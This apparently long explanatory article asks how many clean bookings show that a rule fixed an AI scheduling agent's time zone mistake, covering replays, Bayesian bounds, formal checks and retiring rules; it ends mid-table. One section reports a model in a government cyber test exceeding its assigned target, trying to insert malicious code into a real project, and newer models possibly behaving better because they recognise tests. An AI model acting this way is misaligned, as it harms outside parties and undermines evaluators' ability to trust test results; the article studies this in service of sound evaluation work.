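At an average of three clock-change bookings a month, the manager would wait nine months for another 27, and in practice they would come in two short bursts a year. It is much quicker to test a copy of the agent. The manager can send it 27 made-up requests for meetings that fall in the last week of March and have the results in an afternoon.

Replaying the six requests that went wrong is a sensible minimum, but the manager wrote the rule with those six in mind, so success on them is weak evidence about the next request. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum post about testing AI systems, recommends checking a fix on randomized scenarios of the same kind that were not used in training. For the office, this means requests with new cities, dates and wording.

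A replay counts as an exposure only if the mistake could happen in it. The manager can check this by running the same requests through a copy of the agent without the rule. An agent with a 5% error rate would get 100 requests in a row right less than 1% of the time, so if the copy does, the replays have left out whatever caused the mistakes. For example, the real requests may have come in long email threads that mentioned three cities, while each replay mentions only one.

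### How far a record from prepared starts reaches

Developers use a form of replay to judge whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps. They divide the task into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state at each one. Success is the worrying event in these tests, so a clean record is one in which the agent never passes a milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts in real use such a record covers.

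They took a published record from 2024 in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They wanted 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing the whole task would stay below 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 according to a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record covers only ten. (Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.)

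The gap arises because an agent that keeps its progress has more ways to finish. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate compatible with the record is 8.8% per milestone. An agent that has to start over after a failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000 from any given starting point. One that keeps its progress needs any four successes, with as many failures in between as its attempts allow. An agent that keeps notes or half-finished work between sessions is closer to this second case, so its developers can claim much less from the same forty runs.

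Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests themselves do not check. The assumption is that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the rates in real use, whatever has happened to the agent beforehand. It isn't enough for this to hold on average, because attempts can share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones and a certain condition is present 10% of the time. The agent passes both milestones when it is present and neither when it is absent. Testing each milestone from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would suggest a 1% chance of passing both, when the true chance is 10%. The paper also cites earlier work in which estimates built from milestones were lower than the rate at which agents completed whole tasks.

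The manager makes the same assumption, but about errors instead of successes. If every replay starts with the attendees' cities filled in, a clean record shows only that the agent can convert times correctly, not that it can find out where people are. If a colleague is travelling but their profile still lists London, the agent would make a wrong booking in real use but never in a replay.

### When the agent recognizes the test

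A replay can also differ from real use by looking like a test, which only matters to a capable agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI models' hacking skills with internet access switched on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned target and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Its actions caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

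AISI then simulated the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security exercise. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did this much less often, in 0.3% of runs for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

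The newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they are better aligned, meaning they keep more closely to what people intend, or because they recognized the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

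The check with an uncorrected agent shows only that the tasks trigger the mistake in that agent. Mythos 5 misbehaved in most of the replays, so they clearly contained the trigger for that model, but a newer model might recognize a scenario that fooled the old one as a test. Its clean record would then show only how it behaves in tests, and the upper bound, however low, would apply only to that behavior.

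A model that recognises a replay as a test may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it believes nobody real is affected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models say so in real use too. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real person it was targeting as simulated. Testers therefore can't easily dismiss a failed replay, and to rely on a clean one they need an argument that the agent would have behaved the same way outside the test.

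Few developers have published the measurements that such an argument needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that recognizing a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's report gives little information on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Another approach is to make replays harder to recognize as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) check how realistic their tests are by seeing whether a model can tell the transcripts from real deployment data.

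A time zone error is usually a slip rather than a choice, so whether the agent recognizes a replay probably matters less to the office. It could still matter if the agent looks up offsets more carefully when a request seems artificial. The manager can reduce this risk by writing the replays in the style of real requests and mixing them in with ordinary ones.

### What survives a new model

The office might also replace the model behind the agent. Every future booking would then be, in Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, a kind with no exposures. If the manager takes that literally, the upper bound goes back to 100%, and the old clean run is no longer evidence that the mistake is fixed.

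Engineers of safety systems often do take it literally. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers retest nuclear protection software from scratch after a failure and repair, and Pan and colleagues take a similarly strict view of AI systems. AISI's figures give a reason for such strictness with language models, because successive models from one company did not steadily improve. In the same 100 scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks went from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5 before it fell. Anyone who had carried over GPT-5.5's clean record would have been badly wrong about Astra. (Recognition may account for some of these differences, but the manager of an agent can't count on that.)

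The argument for a partial restart is that an old version's record is usually some evidence about the new one. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new ones, mostly for hardware, and they try to do the same for software without claiming too much. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend the approach to general claims of improvement, such as the claim that a system is at least as good as one already proven in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar methods for self-driving software, which changes so often that there may be little data from after the latest change. These methods let an assessor use safe operation from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement.

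The amount of retesting needed after a model change can depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose the scheduling agent has reached 299 clean bookings and met the 1% standard when the office switches models. The manager gives the new model an 80% chance of having a 1% error rate and a 20% chance of being back at 5%. After 38 clean bookings, or 19 days, the chance that it has the 5% error rate falls to 5%. If the manager starts from even odds, reaching that same level of confidence takes 72 clean bookings. A full restart takes another 299, or five months.

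Most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the new model is either as good as the old agent or exactly as bad as the uncorrected one. A model with a 2% error rate, which fails the office's standard, would get through 38 bookings without an error 46% of the time. On their own, 38 error-free bookings give an upper bound of 7.6% on the error rate. The manager needs a good reason for the 80%, and the new model's reputation isn't one, because a model can be better at most tasks and worse at this one.

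If the model changes, the manager should restart the count, but that needn't mean waiting five months. The office has 419 saved requests, 120 from the baseline and 299 from the clean run. The manager can give all of them to the new model, with the old rule in place, before it makes any real bookings. If it makes no errors, the run is long enough to meet the 1% standard, to the extent that the replays resemble real use and the requests are varied enough to count separately. The first weeks of real bookings are then mainly a check on whether the replays resembled real use.

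Much of what the manager has learned is about the office rather than the agent, so it is still useful after the switch. This includes how often clock-change bookings arise, what share of wrong bookings colleagues notice, and which requests caused trouble before. The old mistakes are particularly useful because they show which kinds of request to focus on in the replays.

### Edits to prompts and tools

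A full restart is harder to justify after a smaller change. An office that edits its agent's instructions once a month records at most 60 bookings between edits, so if it restarted fully after every edit, it could never meet the 1% standard from real use alone.

In ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change does not affect part of the system. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* treats a program as a set of paths through its components. An update to one component affects only the paths that use it, so engineers need not measure the other paths again.

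This reasoning works for some changes to an agent. If the office replaces the tool that finds free meeting rooms, and the agent never calls it for video meetings, the record for video meetings should still count. The reasoning works less well for new instructions, because any addition can make the agent follow the old ones less reliably. A change to the time zone lookup affects every booking that counts as an exposure, so those bookings need a new record even though the model is the same.

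If the instructions are edited, the manager can compare the old and new versions on the saved requests, as in the comparison with and without the rule. If the new version does no worse, the manager can reasonably continue the count, though the comparison could miss a small increase in errors. With 419 clean replays, the upper bound on the new version's error rate is 0.7%, which rules out a return to 5% but not a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. Several such rises could take the agent past the office's limit without any single comparison showing a difference. The manager should therefore compare each new version with the version that completed the clean run, not just with last month's.

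## Can any run show that the mistake is gone for good?

However long the scheduling agent goes without an error, the upper bound on its error rate stays above zero. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million bookings without an error. An agent with that error rate would take nearly 1,400 years, on average, to make the mistake at this office. The office could never collect a long enough record to distinguish that agent from one that can't make the mistake at all.

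The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior can't show that the error rate is zero either. A uniform prior, like any smooth prior, spreads probability over a continuous range of error rates, so any single rate, including exactly zero, has a probability of zero, and no run, however long, can raise it. To estimate the probability that the rule removed the mistake entirely, the manager has to give that possibility its own nonzero probability before the run.

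### A separate probability for zero

Suppose the rule either removed the mistake entirely, with prior probability π, or left an error rate of p. If the mistake is gone, a run of any length will be clean. If it isn't, the chance of n clean exposures is (1 − p)^n. After n clean exposures, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the mistake is gone = π / (π + (1 − π) × (1 − p)^n)

If we start with a 50% probability that the mistake is gone, and the alternative is the 1.5% error rate that a 70% effective rule would leave, 60 clean bookings raise that probability to 71% and 300 raise it to 99%. But if the alternative is an error rate of only 0.1%, 300 clean bookings raise it to just 57%.

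| Error rate if the mistake is not gone | Probability that it is gone after 60 clean bookings | After 300 | Clean bookings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | over 99.9% | 58 |
| 1.5% | 71% | 99% | 195 |
| 0.1% | 52% | 57% | 2,943 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 51% | 29,443 |

The answer depends on what the manager believes about rare remaining errors. A run of 300 bookings can't correct that belief, because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would usually get all 300 right.

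A single recurrence reduces the probability that the mistake is gone to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, defend this fragility. When a product that people thought free of design faults fails, they normally withdraw it, repair it and form a new opinion of the repaired version. (That opinion should take the failure into account, or the manager is back to restarting the count.)

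Engineers care about a failure rate of exactly zero because it covers any length of use. In one of Strigini and Povyakalo's examples, a system must handle 10,000 demands over its life. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, assessors could show either that its failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000 or that there is a 90% probability it has no relevant faults. The second claim also holds if the mix of demands changes, provided that no new kinds appear. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) likewise define "perfection" as never failing in a particular operating environment, and add that nobody can be certain of it.

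Even odds were only an illustration, and a real prior needs some basis. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues base the prior on the record of earlier, similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini apply the earlier formula for predicting clean runs to such records, counting each success of a method as one clean exposure. If all ten of the manager's earlier rules had ended their mistakes, the next rule would have an 11/12, or 92%, chance of doing the same.

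But the manager can't know that those ten mistakes are gone, only that nobody has seen them since. The experiments on corrected agents don't help much, because they included only a few retests of each repair. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing an error rate of zero with one very close to zero. An agent with an error rate of one in a million has a 99.994% chance of getting the next 60 bookings right, so the difference from zero doesn't matter for planning next month.

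### Taking the worst case

The manager still has to choose an error rate for the case in which the mistake is not gone, unless they use conservative Bayesian inference. With this method, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the least favourable result.

Suppose the manager can defend the even odds but nothing else, and wants to know the chance that the next 60 bookings will be correct, given that the last 60 were. If the error rate is q when the mistake is not gone, that chance is

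(1 + (1 − q)^120) / (1 + (1 − q)^60)

The worst value of q is about 1.46%, which gives an 83% chance of another clean month. The clean run has practically ruled out much higher values, and at much lower ones the agent would rarely make the mistake. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the probability over several rates can't make the result worse. The manager can therefore claim at least an 83% chance without knowing anything about residual errors. For the next 720 bookings, a year's worth, the guaranteed chance is 58%, and it falls towards 50% as the period gets longer.

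A uniform prior for the other half would have given 99% for the next month. This prior assumes that an agent with the mistake gets half its bookings wrong on average. Most such agents would fail within a few bookings, so a short clean run seems to show that the mistake is gone. Assuming such a high error rate looks cautious, but Strigini and Povyakalo call this caution deceptive.

If the manager instead asks for the probability that the mistake is gone, the worst case is a q barely above zero. A clean run then provides almost no evidence, and the guaranteed probability stays at 50% whether the run lasts 60 bookings or 60,000. Without an assumption about rare errors, a clean run can support a prediction about next month but not the claim that the mistake is gone.

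This caution can raise the number of clean demands required about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, returned to the reactor calculation in which a uniform prior required 4,602 clean demands. They kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, from there to a second limit, and above that limit. With second limits between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the system needed between about 39,000 and 52,000 clean demands in the worst case.

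The increase is so large because the uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability on failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If the assessor doesn't say where in that range the probability lies, the worst case can put it all at a rate of around 1 in 4,200, which is low enough for a system to pass a long test and high enough for it to fail later. Much of the confidence after 4,602 demands came from the exact shape of the prior.

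With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future clean operation to zero, no matter how many successes come before or after it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too pessimistic, because it shows that the starting beliefs are too weak to support any claim. Their standard is sensible for a reactor, but Strigini and Povyakalo concede that pessimism can make a prediction useless. They advise anyone with good reasons for a more detailed prior to use it.

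### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations all assume that exposures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, the second probability is 100% and the first result repeats forever. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

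One study assumed a 5% prior probability that test results tend to repeat, and calculated the worst-case confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulated, the confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A system with independent results and any failure rate above zero should eventually fail, so a very long clean run suggests that the tests may all have been easy or that the checks may be missing failures.

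The same thing could happen at the office if the manager checks bookings with a script. Suppose the manager is 95% sure that the script works and the agent's error rate is 0.5%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the script approves everything and the agent still gets 5% of its bookings wrong. The probability that the agent meets the office's 1% standard falls from 95% to 93% after 60 clean bookings, 81% after 300 and 11% after 1,000. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% should have made about five mistakes in 1,000 bookings.

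If the manager instead gives 50 of the 95 percentage points to the possibility that the mistake is gone entirely, the probability that the agent meets the standard never falls below 91%. Salako and Zhao show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that clean tests can't undermine confidence in a system that might be free of faults. They also give an example of a system that passes 100,000 tests but can't be free of faults. If the tests are certainly independent, the upper bound on its failure probability per test, at 99% confidence, is about 1 in 21,000. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

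Clean tests can't rule out dependence this strong between tests, although these are worst cases and don't show that it is common. Other evidence can often rule it out. For example, the manager could put a few wrong bookings in the calendar on purpose and see whether the script catches them. Even genuine failures can help, according to Salako and Zhao, because a failure followed by many successes shows that the results don't simply repeat.

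They also say that nobody can expect driving software based on machine learning to be free of faults. The same is probably true of a language model that follows a written rule, since the rule leaves the old tendency in the weights. A manager who assigns a large prior probability to the mistake being entirely removed needs a better reason than the apparent clarity of the rule.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

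Some systems need error rates close to zero. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail with a probability below one in a trillion per hour. The limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so a limit that strict is not absurd. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test programme runs.

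Even when testers repair the faults they find, total testing time grows faster than the expected time to the next failure, because each improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures of a military-style command and control system during testing. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times.

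They were mostly pessimistic that other evidence could fill the gap. A good record for the development method helps, but not enough. Two versions of a program written by separate teams are more reliable than one, but both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A manager who asks a second language model to check the first should expect the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around complex software so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. At the time, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms were needed as well. The office can still use testing to show that its agent meets a 1% standard, but not that the agent will never make the mistake again.

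### Making the mistake impossible

If the manager knows the cause, waiting may be unnecessary. Suppose all six wrong bookings came from an outdated table of time zone offsets. Once the manager replaces the table with a maintained database, ordinary code will read the right offset every time. If the model had instead recalled the wrong offset from its training, an instruction to look it up would only make the mistake less likely.

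A check on the booking tool, such as one that recomputes each attendee's local time, can stop the mistake whatever its cause inside the model. *Soteria* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a contract that includes a condition every call's inputs must meet. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains how a proof can cover such an agent without describing what happens inside the model. The proof deals only with tool calls and assumes the surrounding software intercepts all of them. If the agent can also email invitations directly, the proof doesn't cover those emails.

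*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that using such checks to block forbidden actions raised task success as well as safety, because those actions would have silently corrupted the data the task depended on. But a check's reliability depends on its rules. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a rule-enforcement system called AgentSpec stopped every hazardous action in tests with physical agents such as robots, but prevented unsafe runs by coding agents in "over 90%" of cases.

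Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how much a simple check can add to a complex system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* summarizes the result. Let A be the probability that the complex part fails on a given demand, B the probability that the check has any flaw at all, and C the probability that something defeats both at once. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most

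C + (1 − C) × A × B

Suppose the agent still drafts 5% of its bookings wrongly and there is a 1% chance that the check has a flaw. Multiplying these gives an expected rate of wrong bookings of 0.05%. If in one booking in a thousand an attendee is travelling and the directory lists the wrong city, both the agent and the check will use the wrong time zone, which adds 0.1%. The total of 0.15% is well within the office's standard before the agent has made any clean bookings.

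The 0.05% is an average of two cases. There is a 99% chance that the check stops every wrong draft it was written for, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that could let through some or all of them. A clean run can still help rule out the second case.

### Proving most cases and testing the rest

A proof that covers only some inputs can still shorten a test. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, consider a program that must fail on no more than one input in a billion. By the rule of three, testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. Now suppose a proof shows that the program is correct on all but a fraction w of the inputs it will receive. If it fails on a fraction f of the rest, its overall failure rate is w × f. Testers then need to show only that f is at most one in a billion divided by w, which takes

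3 × w × 1,000,000,000

clean runs on the unproved inputs. If the proof leaves out one input in a thousand, that is three million runs. If it leaves out one in a million, 3,000 are enough, and if it leaves out one in a billion or fewer, no testing is needed.

Their worked example is a safety monitor that receives small numbers far more often than large ones and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, proves that the monitor is correct on all smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of the total. The condition that triggers the failure may be too hard for the solver, so the testers run the monitor only on inputs of 50 or more. Each of these runs is 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input, which would usually be below 50, where the monitor has already been proved correct.

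The combined method isn't always better than testing alone. Ray and Thakkar tried it on 126 small programs from a public collection and got an exact failure rate for 59 of them, which testing alone can never give. The combined method gave a narrower range for 64 of the programs, but testing alone gave a narrower one for the other 62.

Suppose the office's check is proved correct for all bookings in which every attendee's location comes from the company directory, and these make up 95% of bookings across time zones. In the other 5%, the agent works out a location from an email. It can get up to 20% of those wrong and still meet the 1% standard overall, so 14 without a mistake are enough to show that it meets the standard, compared with 299 ordinary bookings. But only about three of these email-based bookings arise each month, so waiting for 14 would still take almost five months. The proof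 saves time only if the manager can produce such cases on purpose, for example by giving the agent made-up requests.

Ray and Thakkar assume that the program always gives the same output for the same input and that the testers know how often each input occurs. A program that uses random numbers can meet the first assumption if the testers treat its random seed as another input. But requests to a language model are free text, and nobody has a list of them with their frequencies. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that classical proof methods are hard to apply directly to models that work with natural language and produce random output. It is much easier to prove something about the ordinary code around the model, such as the check on the booking tool.

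This works if the code can detect the mistake from the facts it has when the agent acts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of formal checks depends as much on what an agent's log records as on what the rules can express. If the log doesn't show whether a location came from the directory or from a guess, no rule can reject the guesses.

Code can't catch a mistake about what someone meant. If a colleague in London asks the agent to book a call with Singapore "at five", the check can confirm that the invitation shows the same moment in both cities, but not which city's five o'clock the colleague meant. For requests like this, the manager still has to count correct bookings and accept an upper bound on the error rate that is above zero.

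## When can a correction be retired?

The office manager might like to stop checking the agent's bookings and to remove the time zone rule from its instructions. A long enough run without the mistake can justify ending the checks, but not removing the rule. The agent had the rule throughout the run, so its record doesn't show how it would do without it.

Suppose the agent has reached 299 clean bookings, so the upper bound on its error rate is 1%. That bound applies to the agent together with the rule. The record would be clean whether the agent could now get every booking right on its own or would still get 5% wrong without the rule, as long as the rule prevented every error. Another 299 bookings with the rule in force wouldn't help the manager tell these cases apart.

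The manager can therefore check fewer bookings, as long as the rule stays in place and neither the model nor the mix of tasks changes. To find out whether the agent still needs the rule, the manager has to remove it for a while and check bookings more closely than before.

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a report from a small Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI agents, shows how easily people can underrate a rule that works. The business searched its transcripts and found 19 cases in which an agent had started to redo work that was already settled. A person caught 14, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules caught none. The business later published a correction. It had found the cases by looking for a person's complaints, so it would have missed any mistakes that the written rules prevented.

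### Why remove a rule at all?

Each rule takes up space in the model's input. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write short lessons about their past work and merge them into guidelines. With all 191 of its guidelines loaded, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 used 78% more tokens per task, or about 600 tokens per guideline, because the software sends the whole list again at every step. The guidelines were still worth including, since they raised the share of tasks it completed from 79.8% to 89.3%. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% of tasks with no guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for the task.

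Long lists can also make a model overlook the rules that matter, as Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Rules also conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests in the company's own staff sessions that told the model both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. Anthropic warns that when two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

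Other rules go out of date. The calligraphy business once corrected a fact in three places, but its agents kept using the old version because one outdated notice was still loaded. In the office, a line saying that London is five hours ahead of New York would be wrong during the weeks each year between the American and European clock changes.

A newer model may not need the old rules. Anthropic deleted over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its latest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that most of the text was unnecessary for ordinary coding, but weaker evidence about any single rule, because deleting a rule that prevents one mistake in a thousand tasks could leave the average score without a measurable change.

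### How agents prune their memories now

Many memory systems drop lessons based on evidence gathered while the lessons are in use. The IBM system records how many separate lessons went into each guideline, and can limit loading to the guidelines with the most support. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so when it received five items it concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest. After Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand, the share of hard tasks completed rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

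The count measured how often agents had drawn the lesson, not whether it was correct. The system also couldn't detect when a guideline had become stale, contradicted or harmful, and Jayaram and colleagues say they would not let such a system run unattended without that ability. Dropping guidelines with little support would have been no safer, because 144 of the 191 guidelines came from a single lesson each, and an early version that compressed everything into 12 rules raised task completion by only 2.9 points instead of 9.5.

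Another approach is to have a model decide which lessons to drop. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a model reviews the agent's lessons after every 20 tasks and may preserve, revise, merge or retire them. It can keep up to ten lessons from successes and ten from failures. With both kinds, the agent answered 73.2% of requests correctly, compared with 68.1% without memory. This shows that the lists helped, but it doesn't show whether the model retired the right lessons. According to the review prompt, a lesson from a failure doesn't prove that the proposed correction works. And when a lesson does work, no new failures occur to show that it is still needed, so the model could drop it in favor of lessons about mistakes that are still happening.

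Models can be poor at noticing that something has stopped happening. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tested whether agents would drop a rule about a business system after the system had changed. The agents edited the fields that used to trigger the rule between one and eight times, depending on the model. The expected effect never appeared, but none of the agents dropped the rule. They looked for an explanation when they saw an unexpected value, but not when they saw an empty field.

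### Rules based on days

Some systems delete memories after a fixed time. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the memories of its coding assistant, Copilot, would expire after 28 days. GitHub now applies the limit only to unused memories, and using one may restart the 28-day period.

At two bookings a day, 28 days contain 56 exposures. If all 56 were clean, the upper bound would be 5.2%, which doesn't rule out the baseline rate of 5%. The bound would also apply only to the agent with the memory in place. The later version of the rule has a different problem, because it removes corrections the agent rarely needs. A correction for the clock-change weeks, last used at the end of March, would be gone by the end of April and missing in late October. Even a correction the agent needs once a week on average has about a 60% chance of going unused for 28 days at some point in a year, if the occasions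 arise at random.

This design is reasonable for most of what Copilot stores, because Copilot can check a fact about a codebase against the code and easily relearn it if it has been deleted. But an agent that has lost a correction may have to repeat the mistake to get it back. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a system with the same drawback. The system gives every lesson a half-life and retires it once its weight falls below a threshold, so old lessons have to be relearned. It also deletes the records of the failures behind each lesson, which someone would need to test whether the lesson still matters.

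The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) notes that fixed rules for forgetting may discard important but rarely used information. It cites experiments in which gradual forgetting kept memory small and retrieval fast but substantially lowered task performance.

Teams can also review their rules on a schedule. Anthropic suggests adding a rule when its model has made the same mistake twice, and skimming the rules file every quarter to delete whatever is stale. *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes* describes a weekly automated audit for contradictions and for references to things that no longer exist. Both are good ways to find visibly broken rules, but neither can identify a correct rule that is no longer needed.

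### Rules based on votes

ExpeL, a widely cited memory method, gives each new lesson a score of 2, adds a point for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against, and deletes the lesson at zero. If every booking counted as a vote, the time zone rule would have a score of 62 after 60 correct bookings. If the rule then became useless, it would take 62 wrong bookings in a row to delete it.

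Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, show that a partial change is even harder for such a counter to detect. Suppose a lesson's failure rate rises from 5% to 25% because the facts have changed. Successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so the score keeps rising, and the ExpeL counter has at least an 89% chance of never deleting the lesson. To detect this change quickly, the counter should weight a failure about seven times as heavily as a success. In one of their experiments, counters like ExpeL's left about half of 156 stale memories in use at the end, while properly weighted votes left 2%.

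*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes counting successes and failures separately for each memory. In a simulation, the resulting scores ranked memories in much the same order as their true usefulness (a rank correlation of 0.89 after 10,000 episodes). But Simsek stresses that the score measures association, not cause. A rule about clock changes would come up mostly in difficult bookings, so it might score poorly even if it prevented half the errors.

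Votes of this kind can show that a lesson has become harmful, but not that a harmless lesson is unnecessary, because nobody sees what the agent would have done without it.

### Switching the correction off

Anthropic advises users to ask, for each line in an instruction file, whether removing it would cause the model to make mistakes. If the model already behaves correctly without the line, Anthropic recommends deleting it or turning it into an automatic check. This is the right question, but someone has to run the agent without the line to answer it, since the manager can't tell by reading it.

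*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) explains why the agent must sometimes work with a memory and sometimes without it. If a system never retrieves a memory, storing it doesn't change the answers, so its estimated value is zero even if it would have helped. This affected 54% of the needed memories in one benchmark and 67% in another. The paper's remedy is to reserve a few places in the model's input for memories drawn at random with known probabilities. The manager has the reverse problem, because the time zone rule is always present, and can solve it by leaving the rule out at random.

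Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, apply the idea to libraries of "skills", which are packages of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. They withhold a skill, have the model attempt a task written to require it, and retire the skill for that model if it scores at least 80%. They object to retiring a skill when the model scores nearly the same with and without it, because that also happens when the model fails both times. One published rule of this kind would have retired more than half of the skills for which the model failed both times. If the agent gets calls with Kathmandu wrong with or without the time zone rule, the rule isn't helping with those calls, but the manager shouldn't conclude that the mistake is fixed.

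A good score without the skill can also mean that the test was too easy. Wang and colleagues therefore count such a score only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check, which serves the same purpose as making sure that a replay contains the trigger. The researchers also found that varying the tasks works better than repeating them. With three attempts per skill, they estimate that three different tasks would misclassify 11% of skills, compared with 16% for one task repeated three times.

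Deleting the 18 skills that the rule selected for retirement changed the average score on a benchmark of 81 tasks by 0.2 points, well within the variation expected by chance. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19 points. However, only 17 of the tasks had used any of the 18 skills, and the results on those tasks are still compatible with a loss of up to 11 points.

Their 80% threshold suits abilities that a model either has or lacks, but it is far too low for an occasional mistake. The scheduling agent was already getting 95% of bookings right when the manager wrote the rule, so it would have met the threshold for retiring the rule that same day.

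Small trials have the same limitation. The calligraphy business replayed real failures 192 times, using three models, with and without the relevant rule. Its best model repeated the failure in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If the replays were divided evenly, those rates amount to three failures in 32 and one in 32, and the difference could easily be luck.

### What is the correction worth?

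How long the agent must go without the correction depends on what its mistakes would cost. Suppose the triggering situation arises f times a month, each failure costs C, and keeping the correction costs K a month. If the agent's error rate without the correction is p, its failures will cost f × p × C a month on average. Retiring the correction saves money if this is less than K, so the highest tolerable error rate is

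p = K / (fC)

By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below this takes 3 / p clean exposures, which is 3fC/K. At f exposures a month, that takes

3C / K months

The frequency f cancels out. If the situation is rare, the manager learns about it slowly, but it also causes fewer failures, so a higher error rate is tolerable.

Suppose keeping the time zone rule takes the office 30 minutes a month, mostly to update it and resolve its conflicts with other rules. The trial takes two months if a wrong booking wastes 20 minutes, and ten years if it wastes 20 hours, perhaps because a client's whole team misses a presentation.

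| Cost of one wrong booking | Wrong bookings tolerable | Tolerable error rate at 60 bookings a month | Length of a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
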